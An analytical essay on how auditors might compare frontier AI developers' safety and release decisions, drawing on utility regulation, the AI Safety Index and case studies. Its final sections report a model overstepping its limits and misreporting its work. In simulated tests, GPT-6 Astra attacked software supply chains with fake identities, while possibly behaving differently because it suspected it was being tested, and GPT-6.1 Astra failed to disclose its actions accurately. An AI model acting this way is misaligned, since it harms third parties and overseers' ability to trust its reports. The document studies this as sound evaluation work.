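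Comparing developers can't reveal a better option if they all do the same thing. Suppose a filter would take two days to build and would halve the chance of an attack, but no developer has built it. Each company's committee compares releasing immediately with waiting six weeks for a more elaborate filter. It estimates both risks correctly and sensibly decides to release. An auditor who reads the files agrees, and also misses the best option, which was to spend two days building the simpler filter.

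Economists have studied a similar problem with monopolies. Suppose the only water company in a region tells its regulator that it can't supply a household for less than £100 a year. That may be true, or the company may never have tried very hard to cut its costs. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes that the regulator set the price each firm receives according to the costs of identical firms.

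If a water company spends £100 per household and two similar companies spend £80 and £90, the regulator can pay the first company the average of the other two, £85. The first company then loses £15 per household until it cuts its costs. If it gets them down to £82, it keeps £3, because its own costs don't affect what it is paid. The regulator doesn't have to know how to run a water company more cheaply, as long as one of the companies has found out.

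If all three companies spend £100, the regulator can't tell that £80 is possible. But each company still has a reason to look for savings, because the first to find some will keep them. In Shleifer's model, this leads every firm to cut its costs by the socially efficient amount. I doubt it would work as well for AI safety. A developer that finds a cheap way to prevent attacks gets only part of the benefit, because many of the people it protects aren't its customers. Comparing developers would give them a similar reason to look for safety improvements only if someone rewarded them for being safer than their rivals.

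English water regulation illustrates how valuable a comparator can be. Households can't choose their water company, so Ofwat, the regulator for England and Wales, compares the companies to set revenue allowances and service requirements and to identify best practice. When two of them merge, Ofwat may lose a point of comparison. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, therefore has to consider that possible loss separately from the usual effects on competition.

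The two reviews can reach different conclusions. In November 2021, the CMA cleared Pennon's purchase of Bristol Water under ordinary merger law (*Pennon Group plc / Bristol Water Holdings UK Limited merger inquiry*, 2021). In December, it decided that the same merger might have harmed Ofwat's ability to compare companies.

Pennon then bought another water company, SES. The CMA's *Completed Acquisition by Pennon Group Plc of Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK* (2024) raised concerns that Ofwat's cost models would become less precise and that its benchmarks might lose a high or low performer. A high performer matters most for untried options, because it shows the other companies what they could do. The Consumer Council for Water's *Our response to CMA's consultation* supported the proposed remedy, which was for Ofwat to keep separate cost and performance information for SES after the merger.

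Losing a comparator doesn't always matter this much. When the same group bought Bournemouth Water, the CMA (2015) concluded that the merger was not likely to harm Ofwat's comparisons. But there are only a few frontier developers, so an auditor who loses one as a comparator may have very few left.

### Separating the decision from the circumstances

Relative performance evaluation means judging someone partly by how others did in the same circumstances. Suppose a company has several salespeople in one region, and the head office can't observe business conditions there. If one salesperson sells very little, she may be lazy or the region may be in a slump. If her colleagues also sell very little, a slump is more likely.

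Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) showed that competition between people in her position is valuable only as a way to extract this kind of information. Her own sales already depend on things she doesn't control, and her colleagues' sales help to filter those out. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), uses this point to answer the objection that it is unfair to judge her by her colleagues' sales, which she doesn't control.

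The same reasoning applies to developers. Write each developer's result as the quality of its decisions (*Q*), plus a factor that affects both developers (*S*), plus private noise that affects only one of them (*N*):

*R*₁ = *Q*₁ + *S* + *N*₁

*R*₂ = *Q*₂ + *S* + *N*₂

The result might be a score for how well a company avoided security incidents over three months. The shared factor could be a newly published trick that gets around every company's filters. The private noise could be one employee happening to open a malicious attachment.

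An auditor who uses only the first developer's result to judge its decisions makes an error of *S* + *N*₁. If the shared factor and the noise are independent, the variance of that error is σ_S² + σ_N², where σ_S and σ_N are their standard deviations. Subtracting the rival's result gives

*R*₁ − *R*₂ = (*Q*₁ − *Q*₂) + (*N*₁ − *N*₂).

The shared factor has gone, but the rival's noise has come in, so the variance of the error is now 2σ_N². The comparison helps only if

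2σ_N² < σ_S² + σ_N²,

which means that the shared factor must vary more than the noise (σ_S > σ_N).

This table gives the standard deviation of the error when one source of variation has a standard deviation of 3 and the other has 1. With several rivals, the auditor subtracts the average of their results.

| Shared factor | Private noise | No rival | One rival | Three rivals | Ten rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
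| 3 | 1 | 3.16 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.16 | 4.24 | 3.46 | 3.15 |

Comparing a developer with a single rival cuts the auditor's error by more than half when the shared factor dominates. When the noise dominates, the same comparison increases the error, and the auditor would need at least ten rivals before comparison helped at all. METR's report on four companies, for example, would give each company only three rivals.

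Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, found the same pattern when they compared prizes for the best performers with pay based on individual output. Prizes were worse when people faced no shared shock, but better when the shock varied enough. With enough contestants, an employer who couldn't observe the shock did as well as one who could. Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, also favour pay based on relative performance when the environment is very uncertain.

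According to the informativeness principle in Holmström's lecture, an extra signal is valuable whenever it carries additional information about what someone did, however noisy it is. The second row of the table is consistent with this, though it may not seem so, because the auditor doesn't have to subtract the rival's whole result. With one rival, she does best to subtract a tenth of its result, which reduces her error from 3.16 to 3.15. That improvement is hardly enough to make the result worth collecting. A league table can't subtract only part of a rival's result, because it ranks companies by the whole difference between them.

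The kind of result determines which row is closer to the truth. If criminals attack every developer in the same way, the shared factor will probably be large. If one disgruntled employee steals a model, the theft is mostly private noise, and a rival's clean record is weak evidence about whether the company's security decisions were bad.

Even an accurate comparison measures only the difference in quality, *Q*₁ − *Q*₂. A developer can score much higher than its rival because the rival's decisions were terrible. To learn whether the developer's decisions were good, the auditor also needs some independent idea of how good the rival's were.

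### When developers aren't comparable

All of this assumes that both developers faced the same situation, but one may have had a more capable model, different users or an earlier release date.

Shleifer's method can account for differences that the regulator can observe, and health systems try to do this when they pay hospitals. *Hospital Reimbursement in the Presence of Cherry Picking and Upcoding*, by Savva, Debo and Shumsky, explains that hospitals in many countries receive a fixed fee for each patient, based on the average cost across all hospitals of treating patients in the same diagnosis group. A hospital that treats more heart attacks therefore gets more money.

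Hospitals can take advantage of the adjustment in the two ways named in the paper's title. They can cherry-pick, choosing the patients in a group who will be cheapest to treat, or upcode, recording patients in a more expensive group than the one they belong in.

An auditor could similarly count incidents per user, so that a developer with 100 million users didn't look worse than one with 5 million just because it was bigger. But the rates still wouldn't be comparable if one company mostly served schools and the other security researchers. If she adjusted for the share of security researchers, a company could improve its score by classifying more of its customers as security researchers. Adding rivals wouldn't solve this. If something she can't see makes one developer's users riskier by 2 points, her comparison will be off by 2 points even with a hundred rivals.

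Timing can also mislead an auditor. A developer that releases in June has seen what happened to the one that released in March, so it may do better simply because more was known by then.

It is also hard to tell whether two models are similar. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers struggle to assess even their own models. Their public claims about capabilities may be exaggerated or rest on tests that aren't comparable. Some developers keep safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons, and a model's behavior may not reveal all of them. So an auditor who concludes that a rival released a similar model with weaker safeguards could be wrong about both the similarity and the safeguards.

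### When developers copy or react to each other

Suppose four careful developers face the same situation and independently decide to release. The chance that the situation was hard falls from 10% to about 1.4%, so an outsider can be fairly confident that releasing was the obvious choice. If three of them copied the first, the chance falls only to about 6%, the same as for a single release. Four companies that use the same tests and thresholds are less independent than they look, even if they never discuss their decisions.

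Companies may also agree to copy each other. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) models two identical firms that a regulator repeatedly judges against each other. If both keep their costs high, neither looks inefficient. In the model, collusion was harder to sustain when the regulator rewarded a firm for telling the truth. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a reward for the first company to disclose that a safeguard everyone calls impractical does work.

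Comparison can do harm even without collusion. Holmström warns that comparing people who work together can make them cooperate less. A developer that knows auditors will rank it against its rivals may not share a new safeguard with those rivals, even if the safeguard could protect everyone's users.

A rival's choice may also be a response to the developer under review. Say one company releases a model with a weak filter, and a week later its rival weakens its own filter to keep up, as a competitor clause may allow. An auditor who compares the two filters will find no difference and may conclude that the first company's was normal for the industry. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible developer can in this way set the baseline for the rest.

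A rival may also hold its model back in reaction to the first company's release, because that release has already won over the customers the rival wanted. That reason has nothing to do with whether the decision was hard. An auditor who wants to use a rival's decision as evidence should find out when the rival made it and what it knew about the other company's plans. The best evidence comes from a rival that decided before it knew those plans.

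Ofwat's experience suggests that a regulator shouldn't rely on comparison alone. The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the English and Welsh water industry in 2025, recommended merging Ofwat into a new regulator that could assess each company as a whole. According to Frontier Economics' *Insights from the Cunliffe Review*, the Commission concluded that Ofwat had relied too heavily on desk-based statistical analysis. An auditor who compared AI developers' scores without examining how each developer works internally could make the same mistake.

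### Could a fixed standard replace comparison?

A bridge inspector can check whether a bridge will hold its load without looking at any other bridge. If people agreed that a release must carry no more than a 0.1% chance of a serious attack, an AI auditor could do something similar without considering what rivals had done.

This is a good argument for a fixed standard where someone can measure the risk. A fixed standard can also show that every developer's releases are too risky, which a comparison can't. If every developer's releases carry a 2% chance of a serious attack, they all fail a limit of 0.1%, but a ranking would still put one developer first.

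Williams and colleagues note that the absolute risk of catastrophic outcomes is hard to quantify because such outcomes are rare, depend on context and have too little evidence behind them. Comparisons can still be meaningful when the probabilities are uncertain. An auditor may have good evidence that a filter halves the risk of an attack without knowing whether the risk falls from 2% to 1% or from 0.02% to 0.01%.

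People who set standards also often start from what someone has already shown to be feasible. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, as Williams and colleagues explain. The standard therefore comes from a comparison with systems that other engineers have built, even though it looks fixed to the engineer who has to meet it.

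A regulator trying to require a new AI safeguard would face a similar constraint. Developers can all object that the safeguard is impossible until one of them builds it, after which the others can argue only about the cost. A fixed standard can therefore be too lenient when a better option hasn't been tried, because people may accept a 1% risk if they believe nobody can do better.

Some standards don't depend on feasibility. For example, a limit on a poison in drinking water can come from studies of how much makes people ill. But a company can meet such a standard and still choose badly, like the invented company whose model scored below its virology threshold.

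For small decisions, a developer can provide its own comparison. It could give a randomly chosen half of its users a stricter filter for a month, then count the cases of successful misuse and the frustrated customers in each half. Because both groups would be using the same model at the same time, an auditor could compare the two options without needing a competitor. This only works if the company can reverse the decision and the harm is common enough to show up within a month. A company can't reverse the public release of a model's weights, for example, because people can keep the copies they have downloaded.

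## What do existing comparisons between developers show?

Experts grade frontier developers' safety practices, two developers have tested each other's models, and some developers have written rules that depend on what their rivals do. These comparisons mostly cover policies, test results and safeguards, which are easier to see than whether a developer made good decisions.

### The AI Safety Index

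The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies. The institute is a nonprofit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so it isn't neutral. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. They drew on company documents, research papers, standard tests of models, news reports and a survey that the institute sent to the companies.

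Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best and could weight each indicator as they liked. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
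| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The experts graded against absolute standards, so they could conclude that even the best company wasn't doing well.

The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five. If answering were unrelated to rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer surveys. But answering may also raise a company's grade, because it gives the experts more to credit, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in an edition for which it sent no answers, the first time this had happened since the original edition, and a reader can't tell how much of the fall came from worse practices.

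The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, that it can't verify companies' claims, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. For example, it couldn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. The experts also disagreed about how to treat missing information. When they graded the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers.

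Disclosure can also count against a company. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external tests related to internal deployment, and it admitted that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The index recommends that OpenAI evaluate these risks before such use begins, but it makes no such recommendation to the other eight companies, which may have tested earlier, later or not at all.

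That admission concerns an actual safety decision, but most of the indicators cover matters such as whether a company has published thresholds, paid people to find flaws or let outsiders test a model before release. The index can show that a company has a threshold, but not whether its committee was right to release a model that scored just below it.

Outsiders can, however, compare how developers change their published policies, because they can read the old and new versions. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. This is good evidence that the retreat described earlier wasn't peculiar to Anthropic. All four companies were under similar commercial pressure, so the fact that they all retreated isn't evidence that retreating was right.

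### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards so that they wouldn't interfere with the tests.

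Anthropic reported that o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in most of its tests. It also found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than the Claude models to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including some about biological weapons. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the developer's rules when a user's request conflicted with them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to trick them into breaking those rules.

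Anthropic and OpenAI each published some results that favoured the other's models, which makes the comparison more credible. But the results don't always show which model is better. On factual questions designed to cause mistakes, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors. A hospital might prefer a model that declines, but guessing might be more useful where mistakes do little harm.

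The exercise compared models that the two companies had already released. The testers didn't examine why each company released its models, what alternatives it had or what it knew at the time. They also relaxed some of the safeguards that a release committee would have considered.

Suppose one company's model complies with 40% of harmful requests, but a filter blocks 99% of the harmful answers. Another company's model complies with only 5%, but its filter blocks 80%. With the filters on, 0.4% of harmful requests to the first company succeed, compared with 1% at the second. A tester who saw only the models without their filters would find the first eight times as likely to comply and wrongly rank that company's product as less safe.

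The companies called the exercise a pilot and don't seem to have published a second round. Repeating it would be useful even if it never covered safety or release decisions. Williams and colleagues point out that such collaboration could help companies assess each other's models. This matters because several developers have made their own safeguards depend on these assessments.

### Rules that depend on rivals

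When a company assesses a model's marginal risk, it asks how much risk the model adds to a baseline, such as a world without that model. Many industries assess marginal risk, but AI developers are unusual in sometimes using a competitor's model as the baseline. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to this idea, explicitly or implicitly. This table gives the versions they examined, except for Anthropic's, which has since changed.

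| Company and version | How other developers can affect its decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It promises to delay some models, but only if its rivals are far behind or have strong safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may lower a model's security if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
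| Meta, February 2025 | It treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe wouldn't occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Under Meta's rule, two companies with equally dangerous models could each argue that a catastrophe would have occurred without its own model, because an attacker could have used the other one. Neither model would then be critical, even though the world would be safer without both. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

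OpenAI's clause sets more conditions for lowering safeguards. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a model with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If it lowers them, it must announce the change, keep them more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

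These conditions are useful, especially the announcement, which would give outsiders a decision to examine. But "more protective" could mean only slightly more protective. If OpenAI's filter stopped 99% of attacks and a rival's stopped 80%, OpenAI could lower its own to 81% and still meet the condition, even though 19 times as many attacks would get through as before. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would prevent this.

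The clause may not last, because OpenAI was replacing the framework that contains it, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in that framework, much of which dates from 2023.

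Anthropic used to have a similar clause that let it lower its safeguards. Appendix A of its current policy instead sets out when it will raise its safeguards or delay a model. Two of the appendix's three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic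 could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The appendix doesn't require a delay when a careless rival has an equally capable model, which is perhaps the most worrying situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

Anthropic's promises also tend to stop binding it when it lacks information. Suppose it has four relevant competitors and is 80% sure that each has contained the risk, independently of the others. It can then be only 41% sure (0.8⁴) that all four have. To be 90% sure about all four, it would need to be about 97% sure about each. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

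### Why developers compare themselves with rivals

The developers' basic argument is reasonable. If anyone can download a model that gives detailed help with a cyberattack, a strict filter on a similar model may frustrate legitimate users and do little to stop attackers. OpenAI says a rival's weak safeguards could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk. Anthropic used the same reasoning to defend its old clause, and now stresses that the risk to society depends on every developer's actions.

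Safeguards also cost money. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, and a rival without it could use that computing power to serve customers. None of the frameworks explicitly lists competitive disadvantage as a reason for lowering safeguards, but Williams and colleagues think companies may be worried about it.

A company using a clause like OpenAI's could overestimate how capable a rival's model is, or underestimate how good the rival's safeguards are. Either mistake would make weakening its own protections seem more acceptable. Commercial pressure also pushes toward weakening them, so the errors may not cancel out over many decisions.

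Even a company that judged its rival's safety perfectly could increase the total risk by copying its rival's standard. Suppose a rival with 2 million users has a chatbot that gives dangerous health advice to one user in 10,000, or 200 people. A company with 100 million users has a better filter, so its chatbot gives such advice to one user in 100,000, or 1,000 people. If the bigger company lowered its standard to match, that number would rise to 10,000. The total across both companies would go from 1,200 to 10,200, even though the bigger company's chatbot would be no worse than its rival's.

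The argument for copying is stronger for deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one suitable model. But the attacker may not know that the rival's model would help, or may find it harder to use. An attacker might also combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could do alone. For accidents in which an AI system escapes human control, a second risky model adds risk more directly. If each model has an independent 1% chance of causing such an accident, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

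Small increases can also accumulate. If five companies in turn each raise the total risk by 10%, and each judges its own contribution acceptable, the total will be 61% higher (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

A company might reply that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues compare this argument to the case of a worker who inhales asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to make him ill. Each mine's operator could say that its own precautions wouldn't have prevented his illness. Some courts would still hold every operator liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness that all of them helped to cause.

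I find the critics more persuasive about accidents and loss of control than about misuse of a model that anyone can already download. In either case, the company making the comparison benefits from a particular answer. If Anthropic's argument for going ahead depends partly on rivals' risks, and the risk across the industry is high, it must publish what it knows about rivals' capabilities and safeguards and how this affected its assessment. An outside assessor with access to both Anthropic and the rival could check that account.

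### Giving several companies the same decision

To compare how companies make decisions, an assessor would ideally give them all the same decision to make. She could write a case file about an invented model, including its test results, the available safeguards, the expected benefits and a rival's launch date. Each company's release committee would separately decide whether to release the model, restrict it or wait, and would record which evidence would change its mind. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI developers, at least in public.

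The case files could provide evidence much faster than real releases do. In the earlier example, a careful developer held back in 40% of hard situations and a careless one in 10%. If a company held back in four out of ten hard case files, that result would be about 22 times as likely from a careful developer as from a careless one. If one real release in ten is hard, a company with five major releases a year would take 20 years to face ten hard decisions.

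A committee may be more cautious about an invented case than a real one, because delaying an invented model has no consequences. To check for this, the assessor could disguise one of the company's past decisions as an invented case and see whether the committee makes the same choice again. If it would delay the disguised model but had released the real one, the assessor should ask why. The committee might have learned from experience, or it might have released the real model under launch-date pressure that the exercise can't reproduce.

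### Matching real releases

Assessors could also compare real decisions if companies kept records in the same form. The record of each major decision would contain the original plan, the test results, the options the company considered, what it knew about its rivals, and its reasons for the final choice. Assessors could then look for pairs of decisions made in similar circumstances. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's safety measures into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment. If records were organised by those stages, assessors could at least avoid comparing a decision about training with one about release.

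Developers' decisions to hold back are hard to compare when they come at different stages of development. OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, while Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, reports that Anthropic moved the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the quality of its alignment work.

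Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A company could make its next delay easier to verify by giving an outside assessor the planned date beforehand, in confidence.

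### Counting the same incidents

Incident records would help assessors compare the results of companies' decisions, but only if companies counted incidents the same way. A break-in by a hundred agents could be counted as one incident or a hundred. A company might also leave out attempts that its safeguards stopped, while a more cautious rival reported them all and looked worse. Companies would need a shared definition that settles both questions, and they would need to report how much they use their agents so that assessors could compare rates.

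California's frontier AI law, SB 53, made some progress on definitions by specifying the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report to the state. But the definition covers only serious events, and the state's annual summaries, which start in 2027, will combine and anonymise the reports. The public will be able to see whether these incidents are increasing across the industry, but not which company has the most.

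### One assessor at several companies

METR's report on four companies shows that one assessor can examine several developers at roughly the same time. The report covered the risk from the companies' internal agents, not the quality of their decisions, and METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them. To compare developers, an assessor would need to ask each one the same questions and have the same access at each.

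Access currently varies even within one company, a complaint Mother Jones made about OpenAI's four assessors. An assessor who finds eight problems in four months and one who finds three in six weeks are finding them at about the same rate. If they assessed different companies, a reader who saw only the totals might think one company was much worse.

Confidentiality makes companies even harder to compare when they withhold different facts. Suppose an assessor wants to publish 20 facts about each company, and each company independently withholds 30% of them. On average, she could compare two companies on about 10 facts (0.7² = 49%), but four companies on only about 5 (0.7⁴ = 24%). Common redaction rules would help. She could also read everything privately and publish only her conclusions, but readers would then have to trust her more.

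Some companies may not want an evaluator to work for a rival because they worry about trade secrets. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would protect secrets, but it would also exclude the people best placed to compare the companies. An assessment organisation could instead send a separate team to each company, have the teams complete identical forms, and have a third team compare the companies using only those forms. The separate teams might judge differently, so they should first assess the same invented case to find out how much they disagree.

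Working for several developers doesn't guarantee independence. The Anthropic policy advises against choosing reviewers who rely entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. An assessor with five developers as clients could survive losing one, but might still avoid a finding that would upset all five.

### Competition law and new legislation

Competition law, known as antitrust law in the United States, is meant to stop rivals from coordinating when they should be competing. If executives from two AI companies meet to discuss how long to delay their next models, they could be protecting the public or agreeing to give customers less. Developers have asked for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call that request a ruse and propose their own way of structuring safety talks.

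A comparison of past decisions may not need an exemption, because the companies wouldn't have to talk to each other. Each could send its records to an independent assessor after the release, when the launch date would no longer be secret.

American antitrust guidance from 1996 shows what can make sharing information safer. It described conditions under which the antitrust agencies would normally allow health-care providers to share price and cost data. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, and it did not address AI. Delay and an independent intermediary would suit a comparison of release decisions, but combining five companies into one figure would hide which of them had decided well.

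Legislation could remove some of the differences in access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. If the law also gave evaluators the same access at every company, a developer could no longer avoid an unfavourable comparison by refusing to answer a question its rivals had answered.

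Amodei also believes that companies can improve each other without a law, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done this. This is his own account of his company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible. It works best for practices that job applicants can see, such as a published safety report. An applicant is much less likely to choose a company because its committee made a wise decision in private.

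A law could also make some decisions harder to compare. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The wait might make everyone safer, but if it were required, an assessor couldn't tell from a 60-day delay which companies would have waited anyway. She would have to look at what companies did with the time, or at which ones waited longer than the law required.

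## Have outside findings changed release decisions?

It is hard to find a release decision that an outside finding clearly changed. Developers sometimes fix problems that evaluators report, and in 2026 OpenAI delayed one major model and shelved another. But OpenAI says it acted mainly on its own tests, and it hasn't published the records that would show how much outsiders influenced it.

### What happened after 179 findings

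The broadest evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classed 211 as adverse, meaning that a test of an identifiable model or developer found something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

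The researchers then searched for a specific fix for each of the 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A fix counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. In 154 cases (86%), they found no such specific and proportionate response. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

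The 86% partly measures how companies communicate. A company that quietly fixes a flaw counts as not having responded, and so does one that announces the fix without saying who found the flaw. The share of findings with a documented response is

(share the company acts on) × (share of those actions it documents and credits) = 14%.

Companies have publicly documented acting on 14% of serious findings. If they document everything they do, that is the true rate, but if they document only a quarter of it, the true rate is 56%. Because the count is consistent with both rates, the Belfer Center concludes only that there is limited *public* evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify.

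The remaining 25 cases don't prove that outsiders changed anything either. A company may credit an evaluator for a fix it had already planned, because thanking someone is easy and looks good. Most importantly for this question, a response needn't involve a release decision. A company that adds a filter three months after launch has responded without changing its launch date.

The count could also miss some of evaluators' influence. If a developer knows that a government institute will test whether its model can help people make biological weapons, it may fix any problem beforehand, leaving no finding to count.

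### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra too late for the Belfer Center's count, but published an unusual amount about the release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI based this on its own evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

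On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen protections, which it now judged sufficient. It began the release two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber features for a small group of trusted testers.

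OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked the software supply chain by tampering with code that other people's programs depend on. It wrote malicious contributions to an open-source project unrelated to the exercise, created fake identities, and made some honest contributions to win the developers' trust. When AISI stated the limits of the exercise more explicitly, Astra attacked the supply chain in 2 of 500 runs.

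| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What was known by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Paused some internal work on Astra | OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient | Astra had attacked no forbidden targets in OpenAI's own test |
| 3 September | Began the staged release | AISI had seen simulated supply-chain attacks in 60 of 499 runs, and its follow-up tests weren't finished |
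| 9 September | Expanded the system card's discussion of what its alignment tests can't show | No new outside result |
| 28 September | Shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra | AISI published a comparison of Astra with earlier models |

OpenAI evidently knew about the 60 runs before the release, since the system card's log of later changes doesn't list AISI's result. But someone who read only OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary from the same day, wouldn't have learned of the result. The summary describes Astra as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope.

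AISI's 28 September results complicate that claim. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found Astra *more* likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised supply-chain attacks. The system card's account of the test gives no rate for Sol, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI had one when it released the model.

OpenAI had evidence for its claim from its own test, in which it planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. So Astra may stay within its scope more often than Sol in most situations and still do worse in the one AISI simulated.

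There were also reasons not to stop a release over AISI's result. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI couldn't yet tell how much this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacked only targets it correctly believed to be fake, the 12% would overstate the danger. But AISI noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before real security incidents. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI released Astra.

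Other outside testers had little chance of changing the plan because they had so little time with Astra. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days and got four, although under the AEF-1 standard an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Apollo Research had three days. It found little misbehaviour but warned that this was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because references to being tested appeared so often in the model's reasoning.

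### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model didn't accurately disclose its actions.

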